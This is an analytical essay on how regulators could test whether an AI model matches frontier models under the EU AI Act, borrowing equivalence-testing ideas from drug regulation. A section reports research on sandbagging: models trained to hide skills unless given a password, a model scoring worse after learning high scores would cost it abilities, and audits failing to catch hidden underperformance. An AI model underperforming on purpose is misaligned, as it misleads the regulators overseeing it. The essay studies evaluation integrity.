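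EU law does not require a plain test of difference anywhere, but an official could rely on one without noticing. For instance, a provider might submit benchmark results marked "significantly below the leading model", and the official might take this as proof that the model doesn't match. With the 2,000-question result, that statement would be true even though the model is within 5 points of the reference.

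### Why a careless trial can look like a match

The calculations so far assume that the test measured both models properly. Drug regulators worry a great deal about whether a trial can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one, an ability they call assay sensitivity. The standard account is in E10, an ICH guideline on choosing control groups that the FDA publishes as its own guidance.

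Suppose one drug cures 70% of patients and another cures 50%. In a trial, half the patients in each group never take their tablets, and 30% of those recover anyway. The trial's cure rates are then 50% and 40%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 10. If nobody took the tablets, the drugs would look identical.

This carelessness shrinks the measured difference between treatments, which hurts a company trying to show that its drug is better but helps one running a non-inferiority trial, because an inferior drug can pass. E10 lists other ways to hide a difference, such as enrolling patients who would have recovered anyway or who don't have the disease. Doctors who know that every patient is getting an active drug may also record borderline results as successes.

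However, some sloppiness makes non-inferiority harder to prove. Poor laboratory measurements, for example, add random scatter, which widens the interval. A company that wants a match therefore has a strong reason to measure precisely but a weaker one to make sure that patients take their tablets. The European Medicines Agency warns that even unsystematic faults can bias the estimated difference, and that the size of the bias is usually unknown.

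A successful non-inferiority trial doesn't by itself show that it could have detected a difference. Regulators therefore look for evidence that similar trials have regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and for signs that the company ran this trial just as well. Past trials don't always provide that evidence. Established antidepressants, for example, often fail to beat placebo in well-run trials, so a new drug that does as well as an old one in a single trial may have had no effect.

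The most direct solution is to add a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial can detect differences. This is often unethical, because it would withhold an effective treatment from seriously ill patients. In those cases, the European draft requires the company to compare its results with those of earlier trials and to plan the comparison in advance.

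AI evaluators have no such ethical problem. They could run a third model, known to be well behind the reference, on the same benchmark. If the benchmark can't separate those two, a close result for the candidate is weak evidence that it matches the reference. This check would expose tests that have become too easy, as HumanEval may have. Regulators also have something to gain from such a test, because they could use it to "prove" a match between models of very different ability.

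### Testing only one model badly

Testing a third model wouldn't reveal whether evaluators had been careless with the candidate alone. Evaluators can easily get a low score from a capable model by giving it confusing instructions, withholding tools or cutting off its answers too early. DeepSeek-R1's unintended low rank in the example by Hobbhahn and colleagues shows how large the effect can be.

Drug regulators have a similar concern about doses. E10 warns that a drug may appear less effective only because it was given at too low a dose. A drug company would be tempted to underdose the established product so that its own looks at least as good. An AI provider that wants to avoid the extra duties would instead be tempted to weaken its own model's performance, for example by limiting how much computing it may use on each question.

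In the 2,000-question example, suppose that the reference really scores 70% and the candidate 67%, but a strict limit on answer length causes about one in thirteen of the candidate's correct answers to be marked wrong. The candidate's score drops to about 62%, the observed difference becomes −8 points, and the interval runs from roughly −9.8 to −6.2. The provider appears to have proved a shortfall, although its model is really only 3 points behind. Adding questions would make this worse, because the interval would narrow around the wrong difference.

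The table shows who gains from each fault.

| Fault | Effect on the result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Too few questions | Wider interval | Whoever doesn't have the burden |
| Questions too easy for both models | Difference moves towards zero | Whoever claims a match |
| Too little effort to bring out the candidate's abilities | Candidate looks weaker | Whoever claims a shortfall |
| Too little effort to bring out the reference's abilities | Candidate looks stronger | Whoever claims a match |

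Putting the burden of proof on the provider discourages small tests but encourages it to test the candidate model weakly. If the Commission has the burden instead, the provider has no reason to produce useful data. A sensible compromise might be to make the provider pay for the evidence while the regulator sets the testing conditions for both models, including the tools, the number of attempts and the computing allowance. The provider would also have to justify any setting that lowered its model's score. Neither the Act nor the guidelines contain such a rule.

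### When the data can't be trusted

Drug regulators also have to guard against deliberate deception. For example, a company could send the testing laboratory the brand-name product instead of its own generic. A product compared with itself should pass any fair equivalence test that is large enough, and more careful statistics would not reveal the substitution.

Contractors that run studies for many companies can falsify data too. GVK Biosciences tested generics at a site in Hyderabad, India. French inspectors found that staff there had manipulated electrocardiograms, the tracings of volunteers' heartbeats, apparently for at least five years. According to the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences*, the manipulation was so systematic and involved so many staff that it cast doubt on all the site's trials. The agency recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines, and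 the European Commission made the recommendation binding in July 2015. Around 300 others stayed on the market because companies had adequate data from elsewhere.

Whether a generic is bioequivalent depends on blood levels, not heart tracings. The agency also had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. But it didn't need such evidence, because the companies had to show equivalence, and without reliable studies they no longer met that requirement.

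Synapse Labs, a contractor in Pune, was a similar case. The European Medicines Agency's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) reports that inspectors found irregularities in study data and weaknesses in the documents and computer systems used to manage it. The review covered more than 400 medicines, according to the trade news item *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. The agency recommended suspending most of them because it found too little other evidence of bioequivalence, and the recommendation became binding in May 2024. To have a suspension lifted, a company must submit new data showing bioequivalence.

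Countries could postpone suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative, but companies then had to supply new studies within one year. Citeline's *EMA Recommends Dozens Of Suspensions Over Flawed Synchron Studies* reports that around 100 more generics later faced suspension after regulators found irregularities at another contractor.

These cases show that one unreliable tester can undermine hundreds of decisions. AI evaluation has the same vulnerability if many providers rely on the same few testing companies or testing software. The cases do not show that fraud is common, because inspectors don't choose sites at random.

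If the evidence behind a decision turned out to be wrong, the consequence would depend on who had the burden of proof. If a provider above the compute threshold had won its exemption with false benchmark results, the Commission could reverse its decision, and the presumption would apply again. If the Commission had designated a model below the threshold because of a faulty outside evaluation, the provider would have the stronger case for getting the designation withdrawn.

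### Keeping samples of what was tested

Since November 1990, the FDA has required companies and testing laboratories to keep samples of the products they compare, partly to deter fraud. The first version of the rule grew out of a 1988 report by an agency task force, according to Pink Sheet's *Bioequivalence Samples Must Be Retained for at Least Five Years*. The FDA published the final version in 1993 as *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples*. The requirement is now in sections 320.38 and 320.63 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations.

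Whoever runs the study must keep samples of both the generic and the original for at least five years after approval, or after the end of the study if the FDA doesn't approve the drug. If a company or laboratory won't hand over samples or allow an inspection, the FDA can refuse or withdraw approval.

The FDA's sample-retention rules are designed to prevent a company from swapping the product. As the FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) explains, the company sends the whole supply to the testing site, which chooses at random which packages to keep and which to use. The site shouldn't return the kept packages to the company. It stores them in their original containers in a separate area with restricted access, and keeps records that let the FDA trace them from the manufacturer to the study. A third party may store them instead if it is independent of the drug company.

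The regulation requires enough material to repeat all the release tests (the quality checks on each batch) five times. Because modern laboratory methods need less material, the FDA now generally accepts 30 single-dose units of each product. Missing samples are among the most common problems FDA inspectors find at testing sites, according to FDA's *Retention Samples*. If a site keeps no samples, the FDA may exclude its data, and the company may have to repeat the study.

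Retained tablets can expose a company that tested the original drug in place of its generic. They wouldn't have exposed the manipulated heart tracings at GVK, because the laboratory could have tested the right tablets and still falsified the data. Inspectors need the original records to detect that.

### What an AI regulator could keep and rerun

Retaining the tested product could work better for AI models than for drugs. A stored model doesn't decay, testing doesn't use it up, and a copy is identical to the original. A regulator could require the provider to keep the exact version that evaluators tested, along with its instructions, tools and settings, the test questions, the scoring software and a complete log of the answers.

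Custody is harder for AI models than for drugs. A drug laboratory can keep a few bottles of tablets at little risk, but the parameters of a leading AI model are extremely valuable, and every extra copy is another opportunity for theft. The provider could instead keep the model and give the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changed the file, its hash would no longer match. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, so an evaluator would still have to confirm that this model answered the questions.

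Providers also keep updating their models. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so one legal "model" may have many versions. A provider would need to keep each version it tested, and the regulator would need to check whether the version on sale was noticeably stronger than the tested one.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, and to request technical access to do so, if the provider's information isn't enough to assess compliance. Rerunning the provider's original questions is a better check on honesty than testing the model on new ones. Suppose a provider reports 62% on 500 questions and the Commission gets 67%. If the Commission used 500 new questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance. If it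 reused the original questions and the two runs disagreed on 8% of them, the standard error would be only about 1.2 points, and the same gap would be very unlikely to be chance.

Fresh questions can reveal that a developer trained the reference model on the benchmark questions, which would exaggerate its lead, or trained the candidate to fail those particular questions. Ideally, a regulator would therefore use fresh questions as well.

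A rerun will not correct a weak test if the regulator copies the provider's settings. The regulator can check the logs for answers cut off at a length limit, failed tools, and refusals of questions the model could probably have answered, then rerun the model under better conditions. But if the model itself holds back, it may do so under those conditions too.

### Models that underperform on purpose

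Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. Either the developer or the model can be responsible. A developer might train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, or a model might answer badly because it has inferred what a good score would lead to.

Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. They got leading models of the time to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary questions, in some cases just by instructing them to. They also trained models to withhold knowledge unless given a password and to aim for particular scores. A provider that could do this could place its model just below a legal margin.

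In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues tested whether models would deliberately underperform without being told to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered nearly every arithmetic question correctly under ordinary conditions. It got only about a third right after reading in a researcher-supplied file that a high score would lead its developer to remove its arithmetic skills. The situation was artificial, so the result shows that a model can behave this way but not how often it happens in real evaluations.

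Sandbagging is also hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare several models, some of which secretly underperformed. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Looking only at the answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Further training worked better at recovering hidden skills, and a single correct demonstration could be enough. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove sandbagging.

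A regulator running a parity test may not need to know whether a model was sandbagging, because it could give the candidate and the reference the same further training and compare their scores afterwards. If it trained only the candidate, a model that wasn't sandbagging might gain a few points and appear to match a reference that hadn't been trained further. But to train both, the regulator would need deep access to each model, and the reference will often belong to a competitor that has no part in the dispute.

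## How wide the margin should be

In the example with 2,000 questions, the interval for the difference ran from −4.6 to −1.4 percentage points, so the candidate counted as a match with a margin of 5 points. With a margin of 3 points, neither side could have proved its case, and with a margin of 1 point, the provider could have proved a shortfall. Whoever picks the margin can therefore decide the case on the same data, and needs a reason for the number.

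There are four common ways to justify a margin: by convention, as a share of an effect measured in earlier studies, by the reference's variability, and by the practical consequences of a difference.

### Convention

A conventional margin is a round number that people have agreed on, like the 20% behind the 80–125% rule for generic drugs. Its great advantage is that nobody can adjust it to suit a particular product. A provider would also know the margin before spending money on tests.

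The 20% margin is a convention that people came to trust through decades of approved generics. No comparable record exists for AI models. If a regulator chose a margin of 5 percentage points, it would be choosing a familiar number, and nobody would know whether models 5 points apart differ in any way that matters.

### A share of a known effect

The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials derives the margin from the older drug's known effect, using two quantities. M1 is the whole effect that the older drug can be assumed to have in the new trial, compared with a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept, and it cannot be greater than M1.

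Suppose that in past trials an antibiotic cured 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo did, with a 95% interval from 12 to 28. A cautious statistician takes the lower end, so M1 is 12 points. If doctors insist that a new antibiotic keep at least half of the effect, M2 is 6 points. Three possible results of a trial against the old antibiotic show what each quantity does:

- If the interval for the difference runs from −5 to +3, the new drug passes, because the data rule out a loss of 6 points or more.
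- If it runs from −9 to +1, the new drug fails on M2. It is still probably better than a placebo, because the data rule out a loss of the full 12 points.
- If it runs from −14 to −2, the trial hasn't shown that the new drug works at all.

The calculation assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in the past trials. If bacteria have become resistant to it, its effect may now be only 4 points, and a new drug that is 5 points worse could pass while doing nothing. The FDA therefore tells companies to reduce M1 when they doubt the assumption.

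A regulator applying this method to AI would need a counterpart to the placebo. The previous generation of models is a better choice than random guessing, which makes the margin too wide. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so a frontier model at 70% has an "effect" of 45 points, and half of that is a margin of 22.5 points. If the comparison is instead with an older model that scores 50%, and each model answers its own set of 2,000 questions, the 95% interval for the frontier's lead runs from about 17 to 23 points. Half of the low end gives a margin of 8.5 points, and a match would then mean that the candidate has at least half of the latest generation's gain.

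Unlike a bare 5 points, that has a meaning people could sensibly debate. However, the result depends on which older model serves as the baseline, and choosing "half" is also a judgement.

### The reference's own variability

The scaled limits for highly variable drugs, the FDA's withdrawn margin of 1.5 standard deviations for biosimilars and EFSA's limits for crops are all based on natural variation. The argument is that a candidate should count as the same as the reference if it differs from the reference by no more than the reference itself varies.

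An evaluator could measure this variation for an AI model by running the reference model several times. If the reference model's score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points from run to run, a multiplier of 1.5 gives a margin of 1.8 points. But many evaluators set models to give the same answer every time, which would reduce the variation, and therefore the margin, almost to zero. Unclear prompts or unreliable tools would widen the margin. In both cases the margin would depend on how the evaluator ran the test and not on how large a difference in capability matters.

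Basing the margin on the spread between the leading models would more closely match EFSA's method, which bases its limits on the spread between commercial crop varieties. A regulator would first have to decide which models are in the leading group.

### A difference that matters in use

Most people would agree that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters. Under the EU AI Act, a difference between AI models matters if it changes systemic risk, so a regulator would ask how far behind the frontier a model must be before it stops posing the risks that justify the extra duties.

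The right rule may be a fixed threshold rather than a margin. Suppose, as before, that a model becomes hazardous once it completes 60% of a set of biological planning tasks. If the best model completes 70%, the right margin is 10 points, and if the best model completes 90%, it is 30 points. A regulator who adjusts the margin this way is applying a fixed threshold of 60%, which many critics of parity tests wanted in the first place.

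Consequences are still useful for checking a margin chosen another way. If experts can name a dangerous task that the frontier model can do and a model judged to match it can't, the margin is probably too wide for that kind of task. But gathering this evidence takes a lot of work, because researchers have to watch people attempt real tasks with each model.

### How AI researchers have chosen

AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests, and some recent papers justify their margins much better than others.

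*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points. Forty-seven people rated how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions followed an expert's answer. Eight models deviated from the expert answers by 77.6% to 80.5% on the study's scale, and the other two deviated much less. All 28 pairs among the eight passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, and 24 passed with a 3-point margin.

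The researchers justify 5 points as small beside the gap between the eight models and the better two, which they put at 30 to 48 points depending on the subject. This resembles the FDA's share of a known effect, but the gap comes from the same study, although the paper calls the margin pre-specified. The paper also reports a gap of only 19 points for specialist knowledge, so there the margin is about a quarter of the gap. And a large gap elsewhere can't show that a small one is harmless. (The ratings also measure closeness to one reference answer, so a correct answer that took a different approach could score badly.)

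The test that Aledhari and colleagues describe doesn't seem to produce their conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. The test treats each model's scores as a separate sample. By rough arithmetic from their published figures, this would leave the most distant pairs slightly outside the 5-point margin. Comparing the models' scores question by question would bring those pairs inside it.

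A margin can also come from a formula. Wei, Chen and Stinis (2025), in *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks*, compared neural networks that solve physics equations. They set the margin at 20% of the baseline network's smallest error across the test cases, citing the 20% rule for drugs. They prefer this to an arbitrary margin because it is calculated from the data.

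The analogy is weak because the drug rule sets its margin at 20% of a typical exposure, while this margin depends on the single case the baseline happened to solve best. Adding test cases can only lower that minimum, so a larger study gets a stricter margin for no scientific reason. Wei and colleagues also assume that two networks differ by more than the margin whenever the test fails to show equivalence, although Schuirmann had warned that a failed equivalence test doesn't prove a difference. In one comparison by Wei and colleagues, the typical difference was 0.015 percentage points, well inside a margin of 0.04, and they still classed the networks as not equivalent.

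Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, chose a margin of 10 points and gave no reason where they introduced it. They tested whether AI agents fix software faults as often when they plan first as when they start work directly. With a tight limit on the amount of text, planning lowered the success rate by 10.0 points, with a 95% interval from −20.4 to 0. The equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.50 because the observed difference was exactly at the margin. With only 40 tasks, the test could have succeeded only if the observed difference had been within about a point of zero, even with such a wide margin.

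The researchers correctly concluded that this result does not rule out a substantial penalty. When they doubled the text limit, planning came out 29.6 points ahead. A regulator who set a margin without also setting such limits would leave the outcome mostly undetermined.

### Excluding zero and still passing

A small change in the margin can matter a lot, as a study of audio software shows. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues trained a small language model to adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven people rated its adjustments and those of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, for 30 requests each.

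The small model scored 0.115 points higher on average, with a 90% interval of +0.002 to +0.229. The interval excludes zero but lies within the researchers' margin of ±0.25. On these data, the small model is probably slightly better, but the difference is too small to matter under that margin.

The 95% interval, from −0.020 to +0.250, includes zero, so the ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.095). Its upper end also reaches the margin of 0.25, so the result would be on the very edge of failing under the 95% intervals that European regulators propose for clinical trials. With a margin of 0.22, it would have failed even with a 90% interval.

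Stylianou and colleagues justify their margin of 0.25 points by noting that it is stricter than a common rule of thumb, half the standard deviation of the ratings, which would have given 0.44. This shows that they didn't pick the most generous number available, but not that listeners wouldn't care about a quarter of a point. They also ran the equivalence test after the ordinary test had come out non-significant, so a sceptical reader would want proof that they had fixed the margin before seeing that result.

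### Letting the data set the margin

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) calculated the tightest margin at which an equivalence test would still succeed, instead of choosing a margin. The study altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked each whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect, the pooled score from 11,216 pairs of trials was about 0.5007. The tightest margin was less than 0.15 percentage points from guessing.

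Reporting the tightest margin a candidate would pass is useful because readers can compare it with whatever margin they think right. In the 2,000-question example, the evaluator would report that the candidate is less than about 4.6 points behind. The Commission would still have to decide whether 4.6 points counts as a match, and if it decided only after seeing the number, it could favour or punish a particular company. A regulator could ask every provider to report the tightest margin and still publish its own margin in advance.

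In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) use the data to set a margin that gives the test the power the researcher wants. Their tests compare whole distributions rather than averages. For an ordinary benchmark, a similar rule would make the margin wide enough for an equal model to pass 80% of the time. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, the margin would be about 5 points with 500 questions, 2.5 points with 2,000, and 8 points with the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

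A regulator can use such a rule to work out what a given benchmark can detect before anyone orders a test. But it would be a bad way to set a legal margin, because a provider that wanted to prove a match could widen the margin by using fewer test questions.

A well-chosen margin doesn't help if the confidence interval captures the wrong source of uncertainty. Suppose evaluators run two models three times each on the same 200 questions, and each model's scores vary by about 1 point between runs. An interval calculated from the three averages would extend less than 2 points to each side, but it would reflect only how much the models' answers vary on these questions. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions, the uncertainty from having only 200 questions is about 5 points to each side. The evaluators could therefore announce equivalence within 2 points when the evidence supports equivalence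 within about 5 points at best.

### Why percentage points mislead near a ceiling

Most of these margins are in percentage points, which are easy to understand, but a 5-point margin treats every 5-point gap as equal, even though the relative increase in errors is larger at higher scores. If the reference scores 50% and the candidate 45%, the candidate makes 55 errors per 100 questions instead of 50, or 10% more. If the reference scores 97% and the candidate 92%, the candidate makes 8 errors instead of 3, well over twice as many.

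The difference matters most in long tasks, where a 5-point gap in accuracy on each step can become a 30-point gap in finished jobs. Suppose a job has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 74% of jobs, and one that gets each step right 92% of the time finishes about 43%.

Drug regulators had a similar problem with blood levels, and solved it by working with ratios and taking logarithms. For test scores the natural counterpart is the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the proportion correct. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1, and one that scores 90% has odds of 9. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

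log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The difference between 50% and 45% is 0.20 on this scale, and the difference between 97% and 92% is 1.03, about five times as large. To see what a margin on the log-odds scale would do, borrow the drug rule's lower limit and require the candidate's odds to be at least 0.80 times the reference's. As in the drug rule, δ is then 0.223. (The number has no special authority for AI.)

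| Reference | Lowest matching score, 5-point margin | Increase in errors | Lowest matching score, odds at least 0.80 | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 10% | 44.4% | 11% |
| 70% | 65% | 17% | 65.1% | 16% |
| 90% | 85% | 50% | 87.8% | 22% |
| 97% | 92% | 167% | 96.3% | 24% |

The two margins hardly differ in the middle of the scale. Near the top, the log-odds margin shrinks to less than a percentage point and allows errors to rise by less than a quarter.

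Such a narrow margin takes a lot of data. If two equal models each get their own random set of questions, a tester needs about 1,000 questions per model for an 80% chance of proving a match when their accuracy is 50%, and about 8,500 when it is 97%. The log-odds scale is also very sensitive to mistakes in the benchmark. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that scores 97% may be perfect, so its log-odds are not a useful measure of how good it is. Scores near the level of random guessing cause a similar problem.

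When a model scores 97%, it usually makes sense to find a harder benchmark. Until one exists, the log-odds scale at least keeps a regulator from accepting as a match a model that makes nearly three times as many errors. The regulator should also choose the scale before seeing the results, because the choice can change the verdict, as it did in the SB3 trial.

### A margin measured in months

People who follow AI often describe a model as some number of months behind the frontier, and a regulator could define the margin in months too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a three-month margin is about 3.5 points and a six-month margin about 7.

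The width of the margin could determine whether open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, count as matching the frontier. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the frontier by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months in its trends report that December. In May 2026 its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, was about eight months behind.

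| Estimate | Lag | Approximate index points | Match within three months? | Match within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 3 months | 3.5 | Borderline | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4–8 months | 5–9 | No | Unclear |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About 8 months | 9 | No | No |

(The conversion to index points is rough for the two government bodies, which didn't use a fixed rate of 14 points a year.)

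The estimates don't directly contradict one another, because they cover different models and dates. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. Developers can train on questions like those in public benchmarks, so a lag measured on unpublished questions may well be longer. None of the three estimates covers models released since May 2026. Still, they suggest that the choice of a margin between three and eight months could decide whether developers of the best open-weight models take on the heaviest duties.

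A time margin is attractive because it moves with the frontier, which suits the Commission's view that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level. It also doesn't depend on one benchmark staying difficult. And it fits the argument that the law should concentrate on unfamiliar capabilities, since people have had six months to study most of what a model six months behind can do.

The main weakness of a margin set in months is that the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best model scores 152 on the index from March until the end of August, and a rival releases one scoring 160 on 1 September. That day, a candidate scoring 153 is 7 points behind, which is six months at the usual rate of progress. But it would have been the best model in the world the day before, so by the calendar it is only a day behind.

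The opposite happens if progress stalls. Suppose that nobody beats 160 for a year, and then a new model scores 159. It is one point behind, which is less than a month's progress at the old rate. But a calendar rule with a six-month margin would exclude it, even though it is the second-best model in the world, because the frontier passed 159 a year earlier. A regulator that prefers time margins should therefore convert the months into index points, publish the conversion and update it on a fixed schedule. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the update would widen a three-month margin from 3.5 points to 7.

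The index is also only an estimate. An error of 2 points in a model's score amounts to about seven weeks. Like any overall score, the index can hide uneven abilities, so a model that trails by eight months in general may still lead at finding security flaws.

### Who should set it

Schuirmann's view that subject experts, not statisticians, should set the limits makes sense for AI too. Statisticians can calculate how many test questions a 2-point margin would require, but they can't judge whether a 2-point difference matters. Providers shouldn't set the margin either, because a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties will prefer a narrow margin, and a provider that claims the "similarly safe or safer" exemption will prefer a wide one.

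In the EU, the Commission is the obvious body to set the margin, with advice from the scientific panel. It could put the margin in its guidelines, which would be quick to revise but would not bind providers. A delegated act would have more legal force, and the European Parliament or the Council could object to it before it took effect. The margin arguably belongs with the benchmarks and indicators that the Commission can add by delegated act, since a benchmark can't settle a close case without a margin.

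Before choosing a margin, the Commission could publish a list of existing models with the status each would have under several margins, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested for modified models. Providers and critics could then argue about actual cases, such as whether a particular open-weight model belongs in the class. But officials might choose a margin to include the companies they wanted. Asking the scientific panel to state its reasons for a margin before anyone compiled the list would make that harder.

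## Which model is the reference, and what happens when it changes

A regulator that chooses a margin of 5 points still has to decide which model to measure it from. Suppose, as before, that the leading models score between 66% and 75% on a benchmark. Five points below the best is 70%, and five points below the weakest is 61%. A candidate at 68% misses the first threshold but passes the second.

### Three readings of "the most advanced models"

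Article 3(64) could refer to the single best model, since "most advanced" is a superlative, but the text uses the plural "models". The plural might cover models that lead in different fields. Suppose model A scores 90% at programming and 70% at mathematics, while model B scores 75% and 88%. If a candidate had to equal the best score in each field, it would need 90% and 88%. Neither A nor B achieves both, so the two most advanced models in the world would lack high-impact capabilities.

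The plural is better read as referring to a leading group whose weakest member sets the threshold. Every model in the group matches its own recorded capabilities, so the definition should include all of them. The Commission's phrase "amongst" the most advanced models also supports this reading. Hobbhahn and colleagues adopt it too, recommending a threshold between the least capable model in the leading group and the most capable model outside it.

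This is probably the best reading of the text, but someone first has to decide which models belong to the group. That is easy if the top scores are 75, 74, 72, 66 and 65, because there is an obvious gap after the third model. If they are 75, 73, 71, 69 and 67, any cutoff is arbitrary. A regulator also has to be careful about subtracting a margin from the weakest member's score, since the group may already include models that are only close to the best. Suppose the margin is five points and the weakest member scores 66%. A candidate at 62% matches the group, and if it then becomes a member, the next candidate needs only 57%.

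The third possible reference is a fixed historical model. The word "recorded" gives this reading some support, because it could mean capabilities already on record when legislators passed the Act in 2024. The Commission doesn't treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, so it rejects this reading. "Recorded" more plausibly means that a capability has to be measured before it can serve as a reference, which rules out rumours about a competitor's next model. This leaves some doubt about whether a model that a developer has tested thoroughly but never released can be the reference.

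In a statement published with the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led its drafting wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would have the duties for models with systemic risk. Their reason was that the definition ties systemic risk to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. They also referred to models "on the EU market", which would exclude an unreleased model. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers".

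The chairs thought the compute threshold might soon cover far too many models, citing estimates of hundreds within a few years. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capability, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* also gives the figure of 5 to 15 companies, but defines them as those with models above 10^25 operations. The chairs were concerned that this group would soon be much larger than the group of companies at the frontier.

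Their figure is evidence of what the Code's drafters assumed, not of what Parliament and the Council intended. It counts providers, each of which may have several models, and the fifth-best provider could be far ahead of the fifteenth. A count of providers would also be a strange legal test, since a company could leave the class merely because two new competitors had overtaken it. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with a reading in which the reference is the single best model, and even harder to reconcile with a reference fixed in 2024.

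### How quality can slide in drug trials

A changing reference can cause problems in either direction. In drug trials, the fear is that quality will decline. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and each new drug's cure rate is 3 points lower than the last one's. Every drug can pass its own trial, yet after five generations the newest is 15 points worse than the first. Statisticians call this biocreep. Chains of device predicates carry the same risk. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, raises it for coronary stents and heart valves that manufacturers compare only with the previous generation.

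*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used simulations to estimate how often this would happen in practice. Each simulated sequence had 11 trials. The first compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the measured outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new drug with the current standard. The new drug passed if the data showed, with 95% confidence intervals, that it kept at least half of the standard's effect. If it passed and its estimated effect was larger than the standard's, it became the standard for the next trial.

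They varied the size of the trials and the quality of the new drugs, and ran each setting 1,000 times. They counted a drug as ineffective if the rate on placebo was no more than 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if patients did better on placebo.

In the first set of simulations, each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption, and it can fail, for example, when bacteria become resistant to a drug. The researchers then relaxed the assumption by supposing that the drugs worked only in some patients. The share of such patients varied at random between trials in one version and fell steadily from 95% to 45% in another, as if patients who had found an effective drug no longer joined trials.

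| Effect of each drug from trial to trial | Most sequences approving an ineffective drug | Most sequences approving a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |

These are the highest rates in any setting, and they come from the smallest trials and from settings where the average new drug was much weaker than the first one. In many other settings with constant effects, no sequence approved an ineffective drug. Larger trials reduced the 6.0% rate to 1.0%, but they reduced the 16.3% rate only to 10.2%, because more data does little to help when the reference itself is getting weaker.

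Two further results are relevant to any long chain of comparisons. In one setting with a steadily falling effect, no sequence approved an ineffective drug while the quality of new drugs stayed the same on average. When each new drug was instead typically a little worse than the current standard, 23% of sequences did. The first trial also had a lasting influence. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, sequences that later approved an ineffective drug had overestimated the first drug's benefit by more than the others had. (Only 19 of the 1,000 sequences did so, so this result is less certain.)

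The simulations suggest that biocreep is rarer than the simple arithmetic implies, if the reference is stable and the statisticians allow for uncertainty about its effect. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson ignored that uncertainty, as many as 48% of sequences led to approval of an ineffective drug. Choosing the comparator that would make it easiest for an ineffective drug to pass made almost no difference. But they invented the distributions of new drugs, and it is hard to check whether constancy holds in a real series of trials.

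Returning to the original evidence each time is a sensible precaution. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the reference drug's own placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on its result in a later comparison. An AI regulator could similarly test the first reference model alongside each later one.

### A frontier that rises

The reference for AI models usually gets better over time. A regulator that keeps the old reference will therefore cover more and more models. If it switches to a better reference, it will stop covering models that can still do everything they could do before.

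The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, in the edition published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. To show the size of the effect, the table applies a margin of 5 index points to dated scores from this index, first with a reference that moves with the best model and then with one fixed at GPT-4.

| Date | Best model | Score | Lowest match, moving reference | Lowest match, fixed reference |
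|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 120.8 | 120.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 137.3 | 120.8 |
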